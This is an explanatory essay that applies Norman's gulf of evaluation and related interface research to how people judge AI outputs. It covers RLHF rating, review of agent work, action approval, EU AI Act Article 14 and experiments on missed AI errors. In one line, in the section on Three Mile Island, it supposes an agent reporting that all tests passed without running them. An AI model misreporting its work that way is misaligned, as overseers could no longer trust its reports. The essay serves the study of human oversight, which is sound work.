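# Norman's gulf of evaluation and human oversight of AI: when interface design can make AI outputs judgeable

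## The gulf of evaluation and the people who judge AI work

In human-computer interaction, the gulf of evaluation is the effort a person must make to perceive and interpret a system's display and judge from it whether the system has met a goal. When the gulf is wide, someone can read everything on a screen and still not know whether the job is done.

The term comes from the University of California, San Diego, in the mid-1980s. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) used it to explain why some programs feel natural and others tedious. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) made it part of a broader account of how people act on machines and check the results. People usually attribute the idea to Donald Norman, but in a footnote to the 1986 chapter he credits James Hollan and Edwin Hutchins with the image of a gulf.

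People now face the same problem when they accept, reject, rate or correct the work of an AI system. Most plans for keeping AI under human control assume that these people, or overseers, can tell good work from bad. Sometimes overseers can't because the display is poor, and a designer can do a great deal about that. It is much less clear what a better display could do when the work would be hard to judge in any form.

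### From the goal to the machine and back

A person using a machine has goals in their own terms, such as a warm bath or a letter that looks right, but must work with valves, settings and formatting codes. The gulf of execution is the gap between the person's goal and the actions on the machine that would achieve it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between the machine's state and the person's understanding of whether the goal has been met.

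Bathtub taps, one of Norman's examples, show that the gulfs of evaluation and execution are separate problems. A bather wants a certain total flow at a certain temperature. Old plumbing has separate hot and cold taps, each with its own spout. These control what the bather wants only indirectly, since the total flow is the sum of the two streams and the temperature depends on their ratio. It is also hard to tell whether the mixture is right when the water arrives from two places. A single mixing spout solved this evaluation problem. The single-lever tap later dealt with execution by letting the bather set flow and temperature directly.

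Norman divides an action into seven stages. The person first sets a goal, then forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions, and executes it. In the last three stages, which make up evaluation, the person perceives the state of the system, interprets it, and compares the interpretation with the goal. A sailor making for a harbour, for example, sees a needle against a dial, reads it as a heading of 240 degrees, and then has to work out whether that heading leads to the harbour.

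Norman says that people skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order, and that the mind does not really work in clean, separable stages. Someone who monitors an industrial plant may begin with evaluation. An alarm sounds, the operator diagnoses the fault, and only then does the operator have a goal to act on. Afterwards the operator has to check both the diagnosis and the repair. The overseer's position is closer to this operator's than to the bather's.

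Evaluation also happens at several levels at once, and Norman thought the usual displays did nothing to make this easier. In the chapter's example, a writer prints a draft letter and decides that it looks wrong. The broad intention is to improve its appearance. This leads to a narrower intention, to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, and then to a still narrower one, to change a formatting code throughout the source file. The writer can confirm at a glance that the codes have changed, but must judge separately whether the letter looks better. Software written by an AI system also has to be evaluated at several levels, because it may run and pass its tests and still not be what the customer wanted.

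### Semantic and articulatory distance

Hutchins and colleagues examined why some displays are harder to judge from than others. They treat a display as an expression in a language, with a form and a meaning. Articulatory distance is how much a person must work out to get from the display's form to its meaning, and semantic distance is how much they must then work out to get from that meaning to the question they want answered. A person crosses the articulatory distance in the interpretation stage and the semantic distance in the stage where they compare the result with their goal.

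Their worked example is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but has only a meter showing the current level. Suppose the meter reads 40 centimetres, and half a minute later it reads 43. The operator has to remember the first reading, subtract it from the second and divide by the time elapsed, which gives six centimetres a minute. The operator can then compare this with the intended rate, say four, and conclude that the tank is filling too fast. The display supplied all the information needed, but the operator had to calculate the rate from it. An alternative display from Steamer, a system for teaching people to run a ship's steam plant, shows the rate of change directly, so the operator only has to compare it with the intended rate.

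A designer can change articulatory distance and semantic distance independently. A table and a moving graph of water levels hold the same information, so they are equally far from the operator's question about the rate. But the graph is easier to read because its shape resembles what it means.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrated a large semantic distance with an absurd example. You have to tie your shoes by typing commands to a pair of robotic arms, but you can't see the shoe. You see only 15 gauges showing the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe, so it would be hard to notice that a lace had snapped. The example caricatured real control rooms, where designers gave every sensor its own indicator and left operators to combine the readings. An operator with enough knowledge could in principle do this under normal conditions,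 but it was generally impossible during a fault, when operators most need to know the state of the plant.

Both distances depend on what the person wants to know or do, as well as on the display. Hutchins and colleagues compare a piano with a violin. The piano is more direct for producing a middle C, because it has one key for each note, but the violin is more direct for a player who cares about vibrato, because the fingers are on the string. Similarly, an overseer can tell very directly from a list of passed tests whether a program runs, but only indirectly whether it is safe to release.

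People can also cross the gulf by adapting to the system through practice. An expert user of vi, a text editor with terse typed commands, told Hutchins and colleagues that thinking "delete that word" was enough for the fingers to type the command. They insist that such a user has learned to cross the semantic distance without noticing it, and that practice has not shortened the distance itself. They also describe a subtler adaptation, in which users come to think about the task in the system's vocabulary, and some intentions then never occur to them. This may be acceptable with ordinary software. It is more worrying for an overseer, who after a thousand reviews against the four criteria on the screen could stop considering any others.

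### The classic remedies

The simplest remedy is to make the state of the system visible. Early text editors worked line by line, so users had to imagine the page, whereas screen editors showed how each command changed it. Spreadsheets did the same for calculations by showing the new results whenever a number changed.

Feedback also has to be prompt, because delay makes evaluation harder even when the eventual display is clear. Norman complains about a refrigerator with two compartments and two controls, whose instructions told the owner to wait 24 hours after each adjustment for the temperature to settle. By then the owner has forgotten the adjustment and can't learn anything from the result.

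A third remedy, as with the water tank, is to put the output in the user's own terms. But Hutchins and colleagues point out that the more closely a display fits one kind of question, the less useful it is for others, and that a display rich enough for every question is hard to learn.

Direct manipulation combines these remedies. Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who coined the term, gave it three properties: the object of interest stays in view, physical actions replace complicated command syntax, and every operation is quick, reversible and shows its effect immediately. In the example from Hutchins and colleagues, an analyst plots some data and sees that a straight line fits badly because the points form two clusters. The analyst circles each cluster and analyses it separately. A table would have hidden the pattern, since each cluster's points might be scattered across its rows.

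All of this takes up space and attention. Norman warned that extra information meant to help evaluation can distract a person at other stages, and that experienced users usually cannot ignore the parts they don't need. He saw design as a series of trade-offs with no correct answers but many clearly bad ones. Adding another panel to the screen to help an overseer involves the same trade-off.

Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen proposed for power plants and similar systems, is the most ambitious version of these ideas. Its displays show current readings against the constraints that a process must obey. The standard test case is *DURESS*, a simulated heating and pumping process, whose display *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) describes as organised around balances of mass and energy. If more water enters a tank than leaves it and the level does not rise,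 the operator can tell that either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong, even without having met the fault before. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* reports an experiment in which experts in thermal-hydraulics and novices watched normal, faulty and random events in the simulation, diagnosed them and recalled the state of the system. Overall, the results favoured the ecological display over one that showed physical variables alone. A longer comparison, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, tested such a display against a conventional piping diagram and found faster detection of faults and more accurate diagnosis, although individuals differed a great deal. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) adds that attempts to apply the approach in other fields have raised several usability concerns. These gains are evidence that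 a display can improve error detection, which most interface advice lacks. But the designers of *DURESS* knew the physical laws that every correct state must satisfy, and nobody has equations of that kind for a legal memo or a summary of medical research.

### What a clear display leaves to the user

Hutchins and colleagues warn against equating directness with ease of use. If the interface really does become invisible, the difficulties of the task "get transferred directly into difficulties for the user." A person who struggles because they don't understand the subject may complain about the system, but direct manipulation is not meant to help with the difficulty of the subject itself.

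Vicente and Rasmussen make much the same point when they compare running a power plant to tying shoelaces. Running a plant is hard, and no display will make it as easy as tying a shoe, but they ask that the interface not add to the difficulty.

So interface design of this kind still leaves the overseer needing some knowledge of the domain. The water tank requires very little, since anyone who can compare two numbers can give the verdict once the rate is on the screen. A mathematical proof requires much more. The designer can set it in clear type, number the steps and link each one to the results it uses, which leaves the overseer much less to look up and remember. But the overseer still has to decide whether step 14 follows from step 13, and can't do that without knowing the mathematics. Hutchins and colleagues did hope that new technology would give people new ways to think about a domain,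 and they thought this was its most exciting potential. A representation that can do that may reduce how much the overseer needs to know. The rate display and the mass balance are modest examples, because each spares the operator a piece of reasoning. Most of the disagreement about oversight tools is about how far this can go when the reasoning is long, contested or beyond the overseer's training.

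### Who the overseers are

Three jobs cover most of the human judgement of AI work, and the gulf looks different in each of them.

The first is rating answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters approve of. Usually, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict what raters will prefer, and training then adjusts the original model so that its answers score well. The rater's goal is partly set by other people, since it comes from the developer's written guidelines and a guess at what the person who made the request wanted. The rater also seldom finds out whether a choice was right. A mistaken choice affects more than the two answers being compared, because it influences what the model is trained to produce.

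Other overseers review finished work from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent produces a set of code changes or a research report, and the overseer decides whether to accept it. The overseer usually knows the goal better than a rater does, but the work may have taken hundreds of steps, and the display often shows only the end product and the agent's own account of how it went. This work has all the levels of Norman's letter example, and the lower levels are by far the easiest to check.

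The third job is approving actions, such as when an agent asks for permission to delete a folder, send an email or make a payment. In Norman's model, a person acts and then evaluates the resulting state. Here the overseer has to predict that state from a description of the action, often in the middle of other work. Immediate feedback after a payment is of limited use if the payment cannot be recalled.

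Unlike the users in the original papers, all three judge work that somebody else did. The bather who turns the tap remembers turning it and can turn it again to see what happens, and the analyst knows what the plot was for. An overseer has no memory of how the output was produced, and has to reconstruct from the display what a person doing the job would have learned along the way.

An overseer needs more than a good display. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. The approver is the clearest case under that definition, and the RLHF rater is a borderline one. Langer and colleagues say that effective oversight depends on the overseer's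 epistemic access to what is going on, causal power to change it, self-control, and fitting intentions. The gulf of evaluation concerns epistemic access, which a person lacks if they have a stop button but can't tell when to press it.

### Carrying the gulfs over to generative AI

Researchers in human-computer interaction noticed early that chatbots and image generators do not fit easily into Norman's account. Users of older software carry out operations one by one and see each result, whereas users of generative AI describe an outcome and the system produces all of it.

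In *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023), Terry and colleagues rebuilt the cycle of input and output around this change, with three separate aims. Specification alignment means that the person and the system agree on what to produce, and process alignment means that they agree on how to produce it. Evaluation alignment means helping the person verify and understand the result. Process alignment has no real counterpart in the 1980s papers, because a text editor had no method of its own that could differ from the user's. But an AI system may reach an answer by a route no person would take, and then the usual signs of careful or careless work may mislead the person judging it.

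Subramonyam and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2024) that the difficulty starts before evaluation. Norman's model, they say, assumes that a person can turn a goal into a clear intention, which many users of language models find hard. Their gulf of envisioning covers not knowing whether the model can do the task, how to instruct it, or how to tell whether the output meets the goal. The last of these overlaps with the gulf of evaluation but goes further, because a person who asks for "a good summary" may have no standard in mind until the summary arrives. If the summary is fluent, they can end up judging it by a standard they took from the summary itself. Changing how the output is displayed cannot fix this, because the goal was unclear from the start.

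### When the overseer needs help from AI

Both extensions still assume that the overseer could judge the output if it were presented well and the goal were settled. Where that assumption fails, researchers turn to scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise systems they could not judge unaided. For example, an AI critic might point out flaws in another model's output, or two AIs might debate in front of a human judge.

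In the terms of Hutchins and colleagues, this is an attempt to shorten the semantic distance by having a machine do part of the reasoning, much as the rate display did the subtraction. But the overseer can't trust a critic as far as a rate meter, which computes a known formula and which an engineer can calibrate once and leave alone. A critic's objection is itself the output of an AI system and may be wrong, so the overseer has to judge it too, which creates a second gulf of evaluation. Only experiments can settle whether the second gulf is reliably narrower than the first.

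### What European law requires of the interface

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The National Law Review's list of high-risk systems includes stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

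The article then requires the system to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The system must also enable them to interpret its output correctly, to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on what the system produces.

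The list covers Norman's stages unevenly. Overriding and stopping belong to execution, and correct interpretation is the middle stage of evaluation. The list covers the final stage, comparison, only indirectly, through the duty to enable people to detect anomalies. The article requires people to judge whether a particular output is right only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The article does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg observes that the Act contains few specifications about technical design and leaves the provider to determine suitable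 measures.

None of this is binding yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

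Article 14 also covers less than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. It concerns systems in use, so it does not cover RLHF raters, who work before release. It covers programmers who review an agent's code only if that agent counts as a high-risk system.

Lawyers have criticised the clause on automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty to enable awareness of the bias would be hard to enforce. This criticism fits the view of Norman and his colleagues that the designer bears the major responsibility when people misread a badly designed display. Warning people to read more carefully does not improve the display.

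## How an overseer reaches a verdict, and where it goes wrong

An overseer can reach a wrong verdict for four reasons. The display may omit the evidence needed to decide, or present it in a form that takes too much work to use. The overseer may lack the knowledge or the clear standard needed to use the evidence. Or the display itself may be unreliable. These problems often occur together, but it helps to distinguish them because redesigning the display can fix some and do little about others.

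### Four causes of a wrong verdict

Missing evidence and an unreliable display both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but the light the operators relied on tracked the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. No instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core. One had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff judged the water level from a separate tank, the pressurizer, which was filling up, so they cut back the emergency water and the core overheated.

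To fix this, the plant needed a new sensor at the core and a light connected to the valve itself. A better layout of the same readings would not have helped, and might even have made the false reading more convincing. An overseer is in a similar position if an agent reports that all the tests passed but never ran them.

Interface designers are most familiar with the problem of evidence in a form that is hard to use, and the water-level meter is the standard example. Larkin and Simon (1987) gave a general account of this problem in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. A table and a graph of the same numbers are informationally equivalent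 but not computationally equivalent. Much of the difference comes from search, because the facts needed for one step of an inference may be far apart in a list of sentences, whereas a diagram often puts them in the same place.

Larkin and Simon also explain why the same display can help one person and be useless to another. A strong chess player sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only some empty squares. In their view, physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the rules for inferring anything from them. A designer can provide a diagram but can't give the overseer those rules, so redesign helps an overseer who lacks knowledge only where it can remove the step that required it.

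Even trained people judging very short outputs run into this limit. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. Each programmer judged whether each of ten assertions written by language models was correct, with the functions and their documentation to refer to. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. They reported much the same confidence in both cases.

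One of their examples shows how small the mistakes could be. A function is supposed to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion written for it skips pairs with equal values, when it should only avoid comparing an entry with itself, so it can wrongly raise an error when a number occurs twice. Everything needed to notice this is on the screen, but ten programmers who thought aloud in a follow-up study often compared the assertion with the documentation phrase by phrase, which can easily miss a mistake like this.

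Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English, but overall the comments did not help. The programmers judged assertions less accurately when the comment was inaccurate than when it was accurate. Inaccurate comments also raised their confidence, from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25. Like the valve light, these comments were unreliable displays, and the programmers had little reason to suspect them.

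A designer can deal with an unclear standard more easily than with missing knowledge. If a customer's requirements exist in writing, the interface can show each one beside the part of the output it applies to.

### What rearranging the evidence can add

Rearranging evidence can help only up to a mathematical limit, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) derive for explanations of AI predictions in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They imagine an ideal decision-maker with unlimited capacity to reason who knows exactly how the evidence relates to the truth. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the best score this decision-maker can expect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines the value of information as the loss a signal could prevent if someone used it optimally, and warns that real people may misread a signal or give it the wrong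 weight.

Let X be the facts of a case, Ŷ the AI's prediction and Z an explanation that a program computes from X and Ŷ. Write R for the ideal reasoner's best expected score. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation Z adds nothing, because the ideal reasoner could compute it from X and the prediction Ŷ and then make the same decision. Guo and colleagues prove this using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can never make it more useful for any decision. They also show that the prediction adds nothing if the reasoner already has all the information the AI had.

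The same reasoning applies to most changes designers make to a display. Highlighting or summarising a document cannot raise the best accuracy an overseer could reach from it, and neither can a comment from an AI critic that has read nothing else.

Real overseers are usually far below that ceiling, which leaves plenty for a designer to do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. By the classical measure, the message holds a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since somebody with infinite computing power could decrypt it, but an officer with a pencil learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the classical sense, yet it lets the officer act on it. Kolter and Wilson (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this as one of the seeming paradoxes of information theory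 and build a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

Guo and colleagues looked for the same gap in two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, and highlighting the words that had influenced an AI's prediction raised their accuracy by ten percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what their own decisions already reflected, and no kind of explanation changed accuracy by more than two points. The contrast fits the theory, but highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by seven points, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

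A new observation, by contrast, can raise the ceiling itself. An overseer can confirm that a case cited in a legal memo exists by looking it up, but not by rearranging the memo. A water-level sensor would likewise have given the operators at Three Mile Island information they lacked. A test result also counts as a new observation if it depends on something the overseer cannot see, such as the contents of a database or the behaviour of another company's server. If the whole program and all its inputs are on the screen, an ideal reasoner could predict the result. Running the test then only saves labour, though for a working programmer that labour may be the whole difficulty.

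### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. An overseer rejects 10% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, and so accepts 720 correct outputs and 120 wrong ones. Of the 840 accepted outputs, 14.3% are wrong. If a better tool lets the overseer catch 80% of the wrong outputs, 40 of the 760 accepted outputs are wrong, or 5.3%.

The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, falls from 60% to 20% in this example. The 14.3% and 5.3% are the shares of accepted outputs that are wrong, which *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls the error rate among released answers. This rate matters most to whoever uses the work, and it depends on the system as well as the overseer. If only 5% of the outputs were wrong to begin with, the overseer who catches 40% of errors would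 leave 3.4% of accepted outputs wrong. That is lower than the 5.3% the careful overseer gets with the worse system, so a low error rate in accepted work is weak evidence of good oversight. The paper also shows that when an automatic checker scores answers and releases those above a threshold, a stricter threshold does not necessarily lower the error rate among released answers.

An overseer can also catch more errors by rejecting more outputs, without judging them any better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates better judgement from more frequent rejection using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting something. Suppose the first overseer above lowers the criterion, with no gain in sensitivity, until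 they catch 80% of the errors. If the impressions left by sound and flawed work follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, this overseer will also reject about 43% of the correct outputs.

| Overseer | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Original overseer | 40% | 10% | 840 | 14.3% |
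| Same sensitivity, more suspicious | 80% | 43% | 499 | 8.0% |
| Higher sensitivity | 80% | 10% | 760 | 5.3% |

Suspicion reduces the number of errors that get through, but the suspicious overseer also sends back 341 good outputs, and the accepted work still contains a higher share of errors than the more sensitive overseer's. The last two rows would look the same in an experiment that reported only the share of errors caught. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. If a fifth of the assertions had been wrong, 14.7% of those they accepted would have been wrong.

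### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, so an overseer who checked everything thoroughly might as well do the work alone. Checking is sensible when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the value of the time and effort it takes. That expected loss is the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the loss that catching it would prevent.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) build this rule into a model of a worker who may hand a task to an AI system and then check the result. They call the net benefit of checking the verification surplus:

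surplus = (1 − p) × G × φ(s) − C(s).

Here p is the chance that the AI system gets the task right, and s is the effort spent on checking. φ(s) is the chance that this effort exposes an error if there is one, and C(s) is its cost. G is the net gain from exposing an error, after allowing for the worker's time in redoing the task and the chance that the worker gets it wrong too. The model assumes that each extra unit of effort catches less than the one before, because the obvious errors are found first, and that it costs more.

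To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose 20% of outputs are wrong, a check takes ten minutes, and catching an error saves two hours. An overseer who catches 40% of errors can expect a check to save 0.2 × 0.4 × 120, or 9.6 minutes, slightly less than the time it takes. For one who catches 80%, the expected saving is 19.2 minutes, so checking is clearly worthwhile. This is why Huang and colleagues conclude that people who are worse at catching errors will rationally check less, even if they are neither lazy nor biased. A small difference in ability can determine whether a worker checks the AI's work or passes it on unread. A display that makes errors easier to catch can therefore make each check more effective and also give people a reason to check at all.

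The same calculation explains why checking tends to lapse as systems improve. If only 5% of outputs are wrong and each error loses the overseer two hours, a ten-minute check that catches 80% of errors has an expected saving of just 4.8 minutes. Skipping the check may be fine if the overseer bears the whole loss. But if an error loses the employer or a customer eight hours, and the overseer personally bears only two of them, the expected saving to everyone is 19.2 minutes and the overseer will still skip the check. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to this mismatch between the worker's loss from an error and the institution's.

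The model simplifies real work by leaving out false alarms, so checking never leads anyone to discard a good output. Its basic form also assumes that workers know how often the system fails and how good they are at noticing failures, but Kaufman and Murali's programmers didn't know how good they were at noticing them.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking limits what regulated firms can hand over to AI more than the frequency of errors does. When a system copies figures from a form into a database, a reviewer can quickly compare each figure with the form, so the tool is worthwhile even if someone reviews everything. When the task is mostly judgement, reviewing an answer takes nearly as much work as reaching it. The paper advises firms to ask vendors whether the system can detect its own errors and whether a reviewer can trace its citations, since these determine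 how much work the reviewer will have.

### Where 36 programmers missed the defect

Most oversight experiments record only the final verdict. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the steps leading to the verdict, so we can see where evaluation broke down.

The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, were asked to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each task, the agent wrote a function straight into the participant's file. The participant could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent questions. Before submitting the code, participants had to get it through automatic checks, and were told in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

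Each participant did two tasks in each of three conditions. In one condition, the agent's code was correct. In another, it had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, that made the checks fail and was pointed out in a comment. In the third, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but still passed the checks. One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. Another was in a function meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable. It also merged back-to-back classes because the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

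Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results and handed over broken code in the other 43. Nearly all the participants did some checking of their own, so neglect explains few of these failures.

| Step reached | Tasks | Failures before the next step | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 | Relied on the automatic checks alone |
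| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 | Checked only in a general way |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 5 | Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 | Did not realise what the evidence meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 | Did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | | |

Two of the 28 fixes came from participants who found the defect without a targeted test, so they do not appear in the middle rows.

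The failures fit Norman's stages fairly well, although Dissanayake and colleagues do not use them. In the first three rows, which account for 34 of the 43 failures, evaluation stopped at perception because the participants never produced a result in which the defect was visible. Many had rerun the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to "check" its code without naming anything to look for. Five more failures belong to interpretation and comparison, because the participant had a result on the screen that revealed the defect but did not see that it conflicted with the requirements. The last four were failures of execution, in which the participant reached the right verdict but made the wrong repair.

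Participants had both the requirements and the code, so a sufficiently careful reader could have found every defect without running anything. The right test would have made the defects easier to see, but participants had to think of that test themselves, which meant noticing what the existing checks left out. One who succeeded said that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", and so tried it. An interface could help by showing which requirements have not been tested. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but did not evaluate it.

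More skilled programmers also fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough because the beginner and advanced groups were small and participants rated their own skill, but the correlation is statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than skill, as nine of 12 participants fixed the billing function and only one of 12 fixed the timetable.

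The participants had little idea when they had failed. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The researchers showed them their results after the first three tasks, but this did not noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their performance. Asking the overseer "How sure are you?" would therefore have been almost useless for finding bad approvals. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have worked somewhat better, since participants rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed.

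Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed. People who caught defects also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who was overseeing well.

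Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking then, but they recognised defects much more often. Seeing their first results may have taught them what to look for, though they had also had more practice by the second round.

A visible failure seems to have sharpened attention only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a blatant one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. If this is right, a single success was enough to undo the warning, which would be a problem for anyone overseeing an agent that usually succeeds. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result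 only suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after they had met a blatant one, at 39% and 40%.

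## Showing evidence, explanations and confidence beside an answer

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had to think of the right test themselves, but when an overseer is checking a factual claim, the interface can find evidence and show it beside the claim. It can also add an explanation, a verdict or a confidence score. In experiments, evidence alone has usually helped people or done little harm, whereas explanations and verdicts have often led them to accept more wrong answers.

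### What each display adds

Suppose an AI system writes that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, and an overseer has to decide whether this is accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Human-AI Complementarity* to illustrate a fact-checking assistant they built at Google DeepMind.

With search results, the overseer doesn't have to think of a query but still has to read the results. Linked quotations remove most of that reading. In the example, one quotation gives an adult's daily vitamin C requirement as 40 milligrams, and another gives the amount in 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 milligrams. The overseer still has to compare the two numbers, decide whether the sources are reliable, and consider what the assistant might have left out.

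A written explanation spares the overseer the comparison by stating that 100 grams of strawberries supply more than a day's requirement, so the claim is accurate. The overseer ought to check that this follows from the sources, but can easily skip that step. A bare verdict of "accurate" contains nothing to check. A confidence score of 95% is useful if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of answers with that score are right. But the overseer can't tell from the score whether this answer is one of the roughly 5% that are wrong.

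Designers can also mark parts of the text itself. One method uses highlights to link each fact in the source material to the place where the answer uses it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and were faster with these highlights. The highlights shorten the search for the relevant fact, but the reader still has to decide whether the answer uses it correctly. Another method highlights the passages that the system is least certain about, which shows the overseer where to start checking but not whether those passages are right.

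In Norman's terms, search results and quotations mostly help with perception. Explanations and verdicts supply the interpretation and comparison, the stages at which the overseer is supposed to exercise judgement.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In its main example, a person must decide whether to believe an AI system's answer that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

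This resembles NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. The AI finds a solution and the person checks it, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is wrong more often than the person. It doesn't matter whether the drawn path reflects how the system actually reached its answer.

In the maze example, how much a displayed path helps a person check the answer also depends on the exact question. If the path runs through a wall, the person knows that path is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit is little help, because the person would still have to work out the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

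Highlighting part of a source helps people judge an answer when the highlighted text is enough to verify it. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying "Ulm" confirms the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the system might highlight an opening line about wonderful special effects and miss the verdict at the end that the film was terrible. That highlight accurately shows what influenced the system, but it makes a wrong answer look reasonable. A poor explanation can also lead someone to reject a correct answer.

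To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They count a result as a success if the person and the AI together did better than either alone. There were 21 failures and eight successes. In three of the successes, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. In the other five, the explanations helped, and Fok and Weld judge these to be the only five of the 29 in which the explanation allowed verification.

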